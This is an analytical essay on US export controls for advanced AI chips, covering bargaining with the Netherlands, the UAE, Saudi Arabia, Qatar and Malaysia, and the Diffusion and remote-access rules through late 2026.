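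A statute makes the threat more believable, but this one demands a larger concession. In 2024 a country that complied kept sales to many Chinese factories and the right to license them. Under the MATCH Act, a country that complies must itself ban nearly all the sales that Washington would otherwise ban. Because the Netherlands would lose about as many sales by complying as by refusing, even a completely believable threat gives the Dutch government little reason to give way. It might prefer to let Washington impose the rules and take the blame in Beijing. ASML might prefer a Dutch law, because obeying it would carry less legal risk in China than obeying an American one.

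Offering something in return could change this. The Senate bill calls positive incentives part of the "best and most sustainable path to alignment", but it provides none. An essay in Amuse on X makes a similar point while opposing the bill. It wants Congress to drop the bill so that Trump can find out what Jetten will offer, and argues that a president who must demand equivalent controls by a fixed date can't trade them for something that no committee thought of. The essay is partisan and probably overrates how much the administration would demand if left alone, given that it had already sold Nvidia a way around its own controls, but the argument about flexibility applies to any president.

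The deadline also gives Chinese buyers a reason to stockpile before it passes. Both versions therefore call for officials to report on steps against stockpiling before they grant an extension. At ASML's current rate of sales in China, a 240-day wait would allow roughly €6 billion of further purchases and servicing, if the company could deliver and the Dutch government issued the licences. But a deadline also removes the benefit that the Dutch and ASML have had from slow negotiations since 2023, because each month without an agreement allowed another month of sales.

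So far, the bill has changed more than the allies' positions have. Before a final vote, the House lengthened the deadline from 150 days to 240 and negotiators loosened the ban on servicing, while the Dutch government was still asking Congress to abandon the bill.

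## The United Arab Emirates and its neighbours: chips in return for investment and alignment

Gulf states want to buy more AI chips from the United States than it has been willing to license. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants to rent computing power to the rest of the world. It has money, cheap energy and land, and it hosts American forces, but it makes no AI chips. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have similar plans. All three have needed Washington's permission to buy chips since late 2023, when the Commerce Department extended its chip licensing to the region, and Washington has asked for concessions in return.

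### What G42 gave up first

The main Emirati buyer is G42, an Abu Dhabi company that runs data centres, cloud services and other businesses. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser and a member of the royal family. G42 had used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese companies, and American officials feared that chips sent to Abu Dhabi would end up helping China.

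G42 acted to address that fear before it had received any licences in return. In February 2024 it said it had divested from China and accepted American constraints on its business, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. It gave up its Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In April Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft also planned to provide chips and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the plan worried members of Congress who already distrusted G42.

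G42 had sunk costs, in Fearon's terms. Replacing equipment and selling shares is expensive and slow to reverse, so it was more convincing than a promise to behave. It also weakened G42's bargaining position, because the company could no longer fall back on the Chinese equipment if its talks with Washington failed. Microsoft's arrival partly made up for this by giving a powerful American company its own reason to want G42 to get chips. Even so, G42 waited another 21 months for its first licence.

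### The campus and the stalled licences

The Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to ration chips by country, on the eve of President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* records that on 15 May Trump and the Emirati president watched officials sign an agreement to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The campus will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

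The agreement allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The UAE had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the deal tied chip shipments to matching Emirati investments. This splits a large exchange into instalments, so neither side has to trust the other with much at once. Schelling recommended dividing threats in the same way. But officials have to agree on each instalment, and they failed to do so for most of 2025.

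Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of the deals, gives several causes for the delay. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before it would authorise sales. The State Department hinted at worries about sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about Emirati ties to China. American companies received approval first. By early November the Commerce Department had approved chips for Microsoft's and Oracle's projects in the UAE, and Smith said that Microsoft had met "very strict conditions", according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.

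On 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to the Gulf companies themselves. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions that it does not specify. Each allotment was worth roughly $1 billion. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, a fiftieth of the planned campus. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2025), the Emirati ambassador in Washington welcomed the approval and immediately cited his country's investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories. The UAE received its first batch in May 2026, a year after the campus agreement.

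The delay hurt the UAE more than the United States. The Emiratis had a site and partners waiting, while Nvidia had plenty of other customers, so American officials could use each pending licence to ask for more. But the delay also made the original promise look unreliable, and by early summer 2026 Emirati leaders were openly frustrated.

### What the July 2026 rule freed

By then the United States was at war with Iran, and Iran was attacking the Gulf states in response. On 10 July the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which includes close American partners such as Japan, South Korea and many European countries. It also removed the UAE from two country groups that face extra restrictions over missiles and chemical and biological weapons (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

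The department does not currently enforce its chip licence requirement in A:5 countries, except against companies with Chinese parents, so membership of A:5 would normally have let other buyers in the UAE receive AI chips without a licence. For the UAE, the department kept the requirement and then exempted particular recipients. It also made many other goods easier to ship under Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception that lets companies export without applying each time if the parties meet its conditions.

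| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | no licence | yes | none |
| G42 and its cloud arm, Core42 | no licence | no | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | no licence | yes | none |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | licence, with a favourable review | no | not applicable |
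| State-owned corporations, government contractors and everyone else | licence, unless the department approves them | no, unless approved | not applicable |

The goods eligible for STA include some military items, satellites and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power. G42 can't use STA, so it may still need a licence for the thermal cameras that the department expects American companies to import for their Emirati data centres.

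The exemption for G42 and Core42 doesn't limit the number of chips. It applies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved, so G42 can't pass chips to an unlisted sister company. The general bans on dangerous uses and blacklisted users still apply. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The deadline is a concession to buyers, who had waited much longer for an answer.

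Some descriptions of the rule overstate how far it loosens controls, and others understate it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think tank wrote in The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* that the administration had removed "all restrictions" on chip sales to the Emirati government and G42. That leaves out the expiry date and the remaining bans. Their statement that state-backed companies can now buy millions of chips is also too broad, since the exemption covers two such companies and expressly excludes state-owned corporations. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs argued in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the rule widens licence exceptions rather than removing licensing requirements. That is right for satellites and military goods, but the listed buyers of AI chips no longer need a licence. The headline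 of *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, is closest to the rule's text, describing AI chip access as "limited to approved entities".

The department gave mostly political and military reasons. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and its investments in the United States, which the department valued at over $1 trillion. It also praised Emirati export controls and noted that it keeps an export control officer in the country. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the change to Washington's strategy towards Iran. Emirati investors gained a smaller benefit, because the rule reduces the number of deals that parties must report to the committee that screens foreign investment in American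 companies (Latham & Watkins, *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*, 2026).

The reasons for giving the UAE access to chips mainly concern things it had already done. Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concession on China or Russia. A government that grants access in return for past help can't use the same access to obtain future help unless it can withdraw it.

### The clause about becoming a US company

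The department kept a way to do that for G42 and Core42. In the preamble, which explains the rule but is not part of the regulations, it wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply for approval to keep their status. The binding text is a short note under the list of approved companies. It ends their authorisation automatically on that date, 270 days after the rule took effect, "absent subsequent notice" from the department. The note doesn't mention US companies, so, read literally, G42 would still need the department to act even if it became one.

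The rule does not define a US company either. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service, that they had never seen such language and didn't know whether to take it seriously. G42 might only need to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares or put its sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. The eight American companies qualify as "U.S.-headquartered", a more familiar test in export law that the department could have used for G42 but didn't, and their approval has no expiry date.

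The clause's vagueness helps the department in several ways. The department avoids asking for less than the Emiratis would have offered. In April it can accept a modest change if relations are good or ask for more if they are bad. It also doesn't have to defend a specific demand against lawyers who would ask what national security purpose it serves. The clause is consistent with all three possible aims that EnterpriseAM describes: keeping an exit in case problems arise, having something to trade in later talks, and getting an American stake in the company, as the administration did with Intel.

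The threat is easy to believe because the status lapses if officials do nothing, but the promise that compliance will be enough is less credible. A target concedes only if the concession costs it less than the damage multiplied by (q − r), where q is the chance of suffering the damage if it refuses and r is the chance of suffering it even if it complies. Suppose that losing licence-free chips would cost the UAE 100. If Abu Dhabi sees a 40% chance of losing them if it refuses, because renewal on application seems likely, and a 20% chance even if it sells shares, it will give up at most 20. With a published definition and a firm refusal to renew unless the UAE meets it, the chances might be 80% and 5%, and it would give up as much as 75. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a vague demand tends to bring small concessions.

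The public record may leave out private terms. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials had promised that G42 would become a US company, mostly owned by American investors. If so, both sides may know what the clause means, and the date is meant to hold the Emiratis to that promise. In July, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarised a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*). In September, Bloomberg reported talks about selling a majority stake, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, but nothing was final.

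A sale would undermine G42's business of selling "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa. Sovereign AI is computing power that stays under the customer's own legal control, but American investigators with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring, and thinks the grey area will last as long as Washington sees commercial interest and no evidence of risk. That seems the most likely outcome, since renewal requires only a notice.

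In the meantime, the exemption's short term does some harm. It lasts nine months, but before the war the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, according to Just Security. G42 can fill the halls it already has, but it can't plan the rest of the campus around permission that may lapse before construction is finished. It also has a reason to buy as many chips as possible before April, even if it has nowhere to install them.

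### Whether one concession raises the next demand

Humain's case shows that the size of a request matters little by itself. On the day the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips, the company said it planned to buy 600,000, according to a Reuters report on KFGO. During the same visit, the crown prince raised Saudi Arabia's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion, according to the Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025).

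Just Security predicted in July that Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states would ask for the UAE's new terms. US officials should find it harder to refuse, because they can no longer argue that no Gulf state gets such treatment. But EnterpriseAM reported in the autumn that Saudi Arabia still held a revocable licence while the UAE had a standing status. Washington can explain the difference by the countries' defence ties, since only the UAE and India are Major Defense Partners, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar are Major Non-NATO Allies, a more common designation.

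Qatar got a better deal than the Saudis on 23 November 2026. The US Commerce Department promised licences for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026; "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). Of these chips, 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The terms cover physical and remote access and require checks on customers' identities. Qatar also signed a memorandum on critical minerals, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*, though Qatar's state news agency reported no financial commitments under the new documents.

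The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) compares Qatar's total with the 35,000 chips approved for each of its neighbours in 2025. This exaggerates the growth, because 35,000 was only a first approval and the comparison leaves out the July rule. Spread over the two years to the end of 2028, QAI's allotment is about 50,000 chips a year, half the annual quota reported for G42 in May 2025. QAI gets a third of Qatar's total, while G42 was to get a fifth of the UAE's. Qatar therefore won a larger share for its own company, but it is still subject to the cap and security terms that no longer apply to the UAE.

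Nvidia said on 30 November that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its processors in Israel by 2030. Unlike the other figures, this is a sales plan. Israel probably needed no American concession for it, because in July the Commerce Department was not enforcing the chip licence requirement for Israel's country group.

| Buyer | Chips | Form of permission | Investment promised |
|---|---|---|---|
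| UAE (G42), November 2025 | up to 35,000 | licence with security terms | $1.4 trillion |
| UAE (G42 and Core42), July 2026 | no stated limit | exemption until 6 April 2027 | the same pledge |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain), November 2025 | up to 35,000 | licence with security terms | $1 trillion |
| Qatar, November 2026 | up to 300,000 through 2028 | promised licences with security terms | $1.2 trillion partnership |
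| Israel, November 2026 | over 200,000 by 2030 | sales plan of Nvidia's partners | none reported |

The pledges can't explain much of this. Qatar made its promise in May 2025 and waited 18 months. The sums are also hard to take literally, since $1.2 trillion is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output. G42's exemption and QAI's allotment in 2026 are evidence for a ratchet, because both went beyond the 35,000 chips that G42 and Humain each got in 2025. But QAI's allotment was capped, while the exemption G42 got four months earlier was not, so the terms did not improve every time. Chip production also grew over the same period, and the war made every Gulf government more useful to Washington. A:5 status or an uncapped exemption for Riyadh would be much stronger evidence.

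### What each side could do without the other

The Gulf states' most discussed alternative is China. In 2024 The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* warned that an overprotective American policy could drive Gulf countries to the markets of adversaries. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and two Emirati state funds still invest in China. But Huawei could not have replaced American supply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while the UAE's reported quota of American chips was 500,000 a year. The Emiratis had little to gain by threatening to switch suppliers, and they didn't do so in public. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and Humain vowed never to buy any. Both companies courted Washington by ruling out the rival supplier,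 whereas negotiators usually use an outside option as a threat.

The UAE can't avoid US export approvals by buying from another American designer, because chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals as Nvidia's. Building data centres abroad helps a little. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 in Minneapolis, and it needs no export licence for chips used in the United States. MGX has invested in a data centre near Paris with the French company Mistral. In October G42 signed agreements in Greece that could lead to a computing facility, though EconoTimes' *G42 Explores Proposed Greek AI Factory as Terms Remain Open* (2026) reports that G42 had named no location, capacity or cost. These sites can earn money while Gulf licences stall, which raises the UAE's disagreement payoff, but they don't advance its ambition to make Abu Dhabi itself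 a hub.

Gulf investors have some influence in Washington. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and EnterpriseAM argues that the US administration has good reason to keep such investors happy because the stock market depends on AI. Their influence is easy to exaggerate, because no Gulf investor holds as much as 5% of Anthropic and selling in anger would hurt the seller. The Gulf's energy is a more lasting advantage. American companies struggle to find sites with enough power at home, where voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local measures decided by 20 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

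Military cooperation is probably what persuaded Washington in July. Other countries can host data centres, but few can replace a Gulf partner during a war with Iran. The UAE could hardly threaten to withdraw its help, since it needs American air defence against Iranian missiles, and nothing public suggests that it tried. The war made American officials willing to concede more to avoid a quarrel, even as it made the data centres less valuable.

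### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump said that American technology companies that build AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise take the data centres. According to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, he gave no details of enforcement and said he hadn't yet told his own officials. Business Today's *'Tremendous tax'* quotes him adding that companies "can" still build abroad, so he was threatening to make it more expensive rather than ban it. He singled out Google's $15 billion plan in Finland, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, and didn't name the Gulf.

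Three days later Trump's Commerce Department promised Qatar chips for 200,000 places in American-run data centres. The government would not have offered those chips if it meant to impose the tax, and companies would not want them if they believed the tax was coming. Congress also holds the power to tax, and Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. Trump may have aimed the threat at American voters angry about data centres, whom he was telling at the same time to make developers pay. Either way, the threat has little credibility in the Gulf.

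If Trump did impose the tax, it would fall on most of the planned computing power but spare G42 and QAI, because American companies were to receive four-fifths of the UAE's reported quota and have two-thirds of Qatar's. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* quotes David Bach, who heads a Swiss business school, calling unpredictable American policy both a risk and an opportunity for the region. The opportunity depends on Washington still selling chips to Gulf companies after driving out their American tenants.

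### The case for the deals and the case against

The main argument for the deals is that they make the Gulf depend on American rather than Chinese technology. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the 2025 approvals as part of a policy of "compute diplomacy". Mohammed Soliman, a fellow there, told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf are locked in to each other, and that the region is becoming part of America's global computing network. Critics can answer that Huawei had too few chips to be a serious rival, so Washington approved the exports to prevent something unlikely. They can also point out that the deals make American companies depend on the Gulf, so an American laboratory with Emirati shareholders and servers in Abu Dhabi has reasons to lobby for Emirati interests.

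The other argument is investment, and the strongest evidence for it is that officials held back licences in 2025 until the UAE invested. The July rule removed most of this condition, since it does not specify any investment that the UAE must make before the next shipment.

Critics worry most about control, because a licence lets officials attach conditions, including limits on who may rent the chips. Just Security argues that the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres were conditions of licences that G42 no longer needs, and that the United States has also lost some of its ability to protect model weights stored there. The counterarguments are that G42's exemption expires, that most of the planned capacity belongs to American companies which already protect their own weights, and that a new American rule in November restricted remote access to advanced chips. These have some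 force, but there was a gap between July and November, and an American company operating in Abu Dhabi still relies on the local authorities for the building, the power and much of the staff.

The war is the harder problem for supporters. Iranian attacks in March damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of them. Just Security's economic model assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs excluding computers, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. Under these assumptions, a data centre in the UAE is likely to earn less than one in the United States, which removes the commercial reason for many American companies to go. Soliman replies that Ukraine has built and run computing infrastructure under fire. Builders have mostly agreed with him so far, since the Middle East has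 2.2 gigawatts under construction, more than twice what it already operates. But a $20 million fence doesn't stop missiles, and those projects began under different risks.

The deals are also politically vulnerable. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump family, for $500 million before G42 received its first licence. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase affected the chip approvals and said they would investigate if they won Congress. The timing gives the deals' opponents a reason to reopen them, though it doesn't prove a connection. Soliman doubts that even a Democratic House would completely reverse the policy. The new Congress takes office in January, three months before G42's exemption expires, and the Commerce Department can extend the exemption without a vote.

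## Malaysia and its neighbours: licences, trade terms and Chinese customers

Each Gulf state negotiated for chips separately. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration instead published a single schedule for all countries, which set how many AI chips each could have and what it could do to get more. Companies and partner governments opposed the schedule, and the Trump administration dropped it before anyone had to comply. Eighteen months later Washington replaced it with narrower controls that affect Southeast Asia most. Malaysia has the most to lose, because it has built a large industry housing computers for both American and Chinese customers.

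### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, announced the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but eased the requirement for some. The top tier had eighteen countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, and chips could move to them almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could receive none. The remaining countries, roughly 120, could import a limited number. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) names India, Israel, Poland and the UAE among them. Malaysia and Singapore were also in this group.

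The rule limited each country to 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Some single data centres now hold more chips than that. But the rule also listed ways to get more.

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit, in H100s | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with a small order | about 1,700 a year, outside the national ration | paperwork only |
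| All ordinary buyers together | about 50,000 through 2027 | a licence |
| The same buyers, if their government signed an agreement with Washington | about 100,000 | matching export controls |
| One certified local company | about 320,000 by the end of 2027 | security standards and a review of Chinese business |
| An American or allied cloud company | 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one country | security standards, and at least half of an American company's computing power kept at home |

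This let a Malaysian company look up how many chips it could get if certified, which Hughes Hubbard & Reed put at more than six times the ration for the whole country, and decide whether the extra chips were worth the audits and lost customers. The vague instruction to G42 to become a US company doesn't help its owners make a similar decision.

Fixed terms had drawbacks for Washington too, since it couldn't demand more from a rich buyer or quietly offer a useful ally a better deal. The rule also publicly ranked friendly countries. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle tier, including Poland, which hosts American troops, although EU law lets goods move freely among all 27. Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned that uncertified companies would race each other for their country's quota, which would have rewarded whoever ordered first.

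Nvidia and Oracle criticised the rule as soon as it appeared, and Microsoft argued that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's warning was exaggerated for 2025, because Huawei made too few AI chips to replace American supply. It is more plausible over ten years, because a country that expects rationing has a reason to help a rival supplier grow.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The new administration also planned to negotiate chip access with each country separately, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*, and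 Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia within hours.

The rule then remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026. During those eighteen months, lawyers were unsure which parts still applied, because the rule had also restated some older guidance. BIS kept one important piece, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The episode was discouraging for governments deciding how far to trust American export terms, because the clearest offer Washington had made on AI chips had lasted four months.

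### How Malaysia came to host both sides

Most of Malaysia's data centres are in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore. In 2019, Singapore stopped approving new data centres for about three years because they used so much land and power, and builders went to Johor instead. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

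Chinese demand was part of the boom from early on. In ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Diffusion Rule appeared, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said Microsoft and Oracle had built some of it, probably partly to serve ByteDance, and that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had taken much of the rest directly. Chinese firms could not buy the best American chips after October 2022, but nothing clearly stopped them from renting the same chips in Johor.

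The boom continued in 2026. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months, more than a third of all approved investment, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each invested around RM38 billion. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres would together draw up to 23,500 megawatts, more than peninsular Malaysia's peak demand in 2024, so many of them will probably never reach their planned size.

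### The Huawei plan that lasted a day

When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned companies about Huawei's Ascend chips. In its announcement, BIS said that using them anywhere in the world violated American export law, but in the guidance itself it said only that using them "risks violating" the rules.

Six days later, on 19 May, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would be the first country outside China to run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend processors, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei within about a day and gave no reason. The trade ministry said the system was a private company's project that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

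The announcement made little sense as a bargaining move. Three thousand Ascend chips could not have replaced the American hardware in Johor, so a threat to switch would not have been credible, and the outside-option principle implies that Washington could ignore it. The speed of the retreat suggests that the announcement was not meant as a bargaining move, and that nobody had cleared it with the ministers who dealt with Washington. It was still useful to David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, who already wanted to sell more chips. He cited it as proof that the administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule just in time.

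### Permits and a trade agreement

Malaysia made real concessions over the next five months. In July 2025 the trade ministry began requiring anyone who exports American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates this measure to July 2026, but the ministry announced it a year earlier. The permits apply when a chip leaves Malaysia, so they address diversion but don't affect a Chinese company renting chips that stay in Johor.

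In October 2025 Trump and the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. The United States kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted a list of products. In return, Malaysia promised to align with American export controls, including unilateral ones, and to make sure that Malaysian companies did not "backfill", meaning sell what American companies are no longer allowed to. If the United States restricted imports from a third country for security reasons, Malaysia would adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. The United States could end the agreement and restore higher tariffs if Malaysia damaged essential American interests by signing a trade deal with another country.

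Opposition politicians accused Anwar of giving away the country's independence. The government replied that the clauses applied only to shared security concerns. Even on the government's reading, the wording on export controls was unusually broad. Washington got it by threatening tariffs on furniture, rubber gloves and electronics.

Four months later the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind those tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia had made promises to secure a tariff rate, but the ruling ended the tariffs for every country, including those that had promised nothing, and the agreement's standing has been doubtful since. The Malaysian government still seems to treat some of it as in force, since Anwar told parliament in December 2026 that American conditions were "subject to the existing agreements". Washington can also use other laws to impose tariffs.

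### The remote-access rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its replacement for the Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule contains two separate licence requirements, which news reports often treated as one. The first concerns who uses a data centre anywhere outside the United States, and the second concerns the country the chips are going to.

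The first applies when a supplier knows that chips are destined for a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. "Chinese" here includes any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. An H100 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so 758 of them exceed the threshold; using the rounder figure of 16,000 gives 750. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives equivalents for newer hardware, including 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or five racks of its GB200 system.

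That threshold is low. Servers holding 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, and Malaysia has approved projects totalling 23,500 megawatts. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy more than twice the threshold amount every year without a licence. However, that rule limited the size of purchases, while the new threshold counts the computing power that a data centre makes available to Chinese companies, so a large site with few Chinese customers can stay below it.

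BIS adds together "linked data centres", separate sites that share work and data over a network as though they were one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across them. Suppose a company has three halls in Johor and Chinese clients use 300 H100s in each. Every hall is at about 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit, but if the halls are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the company needs a licence.

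BIS also requires the supplier to collect the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. The check covers customers' customers, because the rules also apply to a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), using separate sites or foreign-made servers does not avoid these requirements.

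The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the operator took no part in the original import. Data centres that were already doing so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider each application on its merits, whereas direct sales to China face a presumption of refusal. Operators may keep running "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos or products for users, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the preamble seems to contradict this by giving such operators only 90 days.

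The other requirement covers chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the commerce secretary can add more. The UAE also keeps a licence requirement, with its exemption for approved companies such as G42. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no licence for the five countries if the supplier reports their purchases to BIS monthly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this exemption doesn't extend to renting out the chips. An American cloud company can bring any number of chips into Johor without a licence, but like anyone else it needs one to let Chinese companies use more than the equivalent of 758 H100s.

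| | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Rules since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned data centre | licence, within a national ration | licence, with no published limit |
| Small order | no licence up to about 1,700 H100s a year | licence |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | limited share of its worldwide computing power | no licence, monthly reports |
| Renting to Chinese companies | indirect limits | licence above 12,000,000 TPP |

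The new terms are better for American companies in Malaysia than the old ones would have been. Malaysian companies are no longer limited to a fixed quota, but they have also lost any assurance of how many chips they can get.

In the rule's summary, BIS also warns governments that Washington will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", though it does not define toleration. Washington may respond by restricting those countries' exports to the United States, requiring further chip licences, lowering their status in the American export system, or blacklisting the people and firms involved.

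### Whether Washington may regulate rented computing

For years BIS told companies that its rules did not cover selling computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale quotes that advice and notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to cloud services, presumably because BIS thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, had told Congress that existing physical controls did not cover remote access.

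Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. In the preamble to the new rule, it now claims that this requirement always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company was behind the purchase or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It says companies that read the words more narrowly should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable", and The National Law Review is openly incredulous about the backdating, since officials had let the rentals go on publicly for three years.

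BIS can reasonably argue that it is regulating the use of a chip rather than the sale of a service. The new requirement applies to hardware, which Congress plainly let BIS control, and export law has long restricted what a buyer may do with an item after delivery. The argument is weakest for an operator who never exported anything and signs a new customer, because to regulate that operator, BIS has to call the change of customer a "transfer" even though no chip moves.

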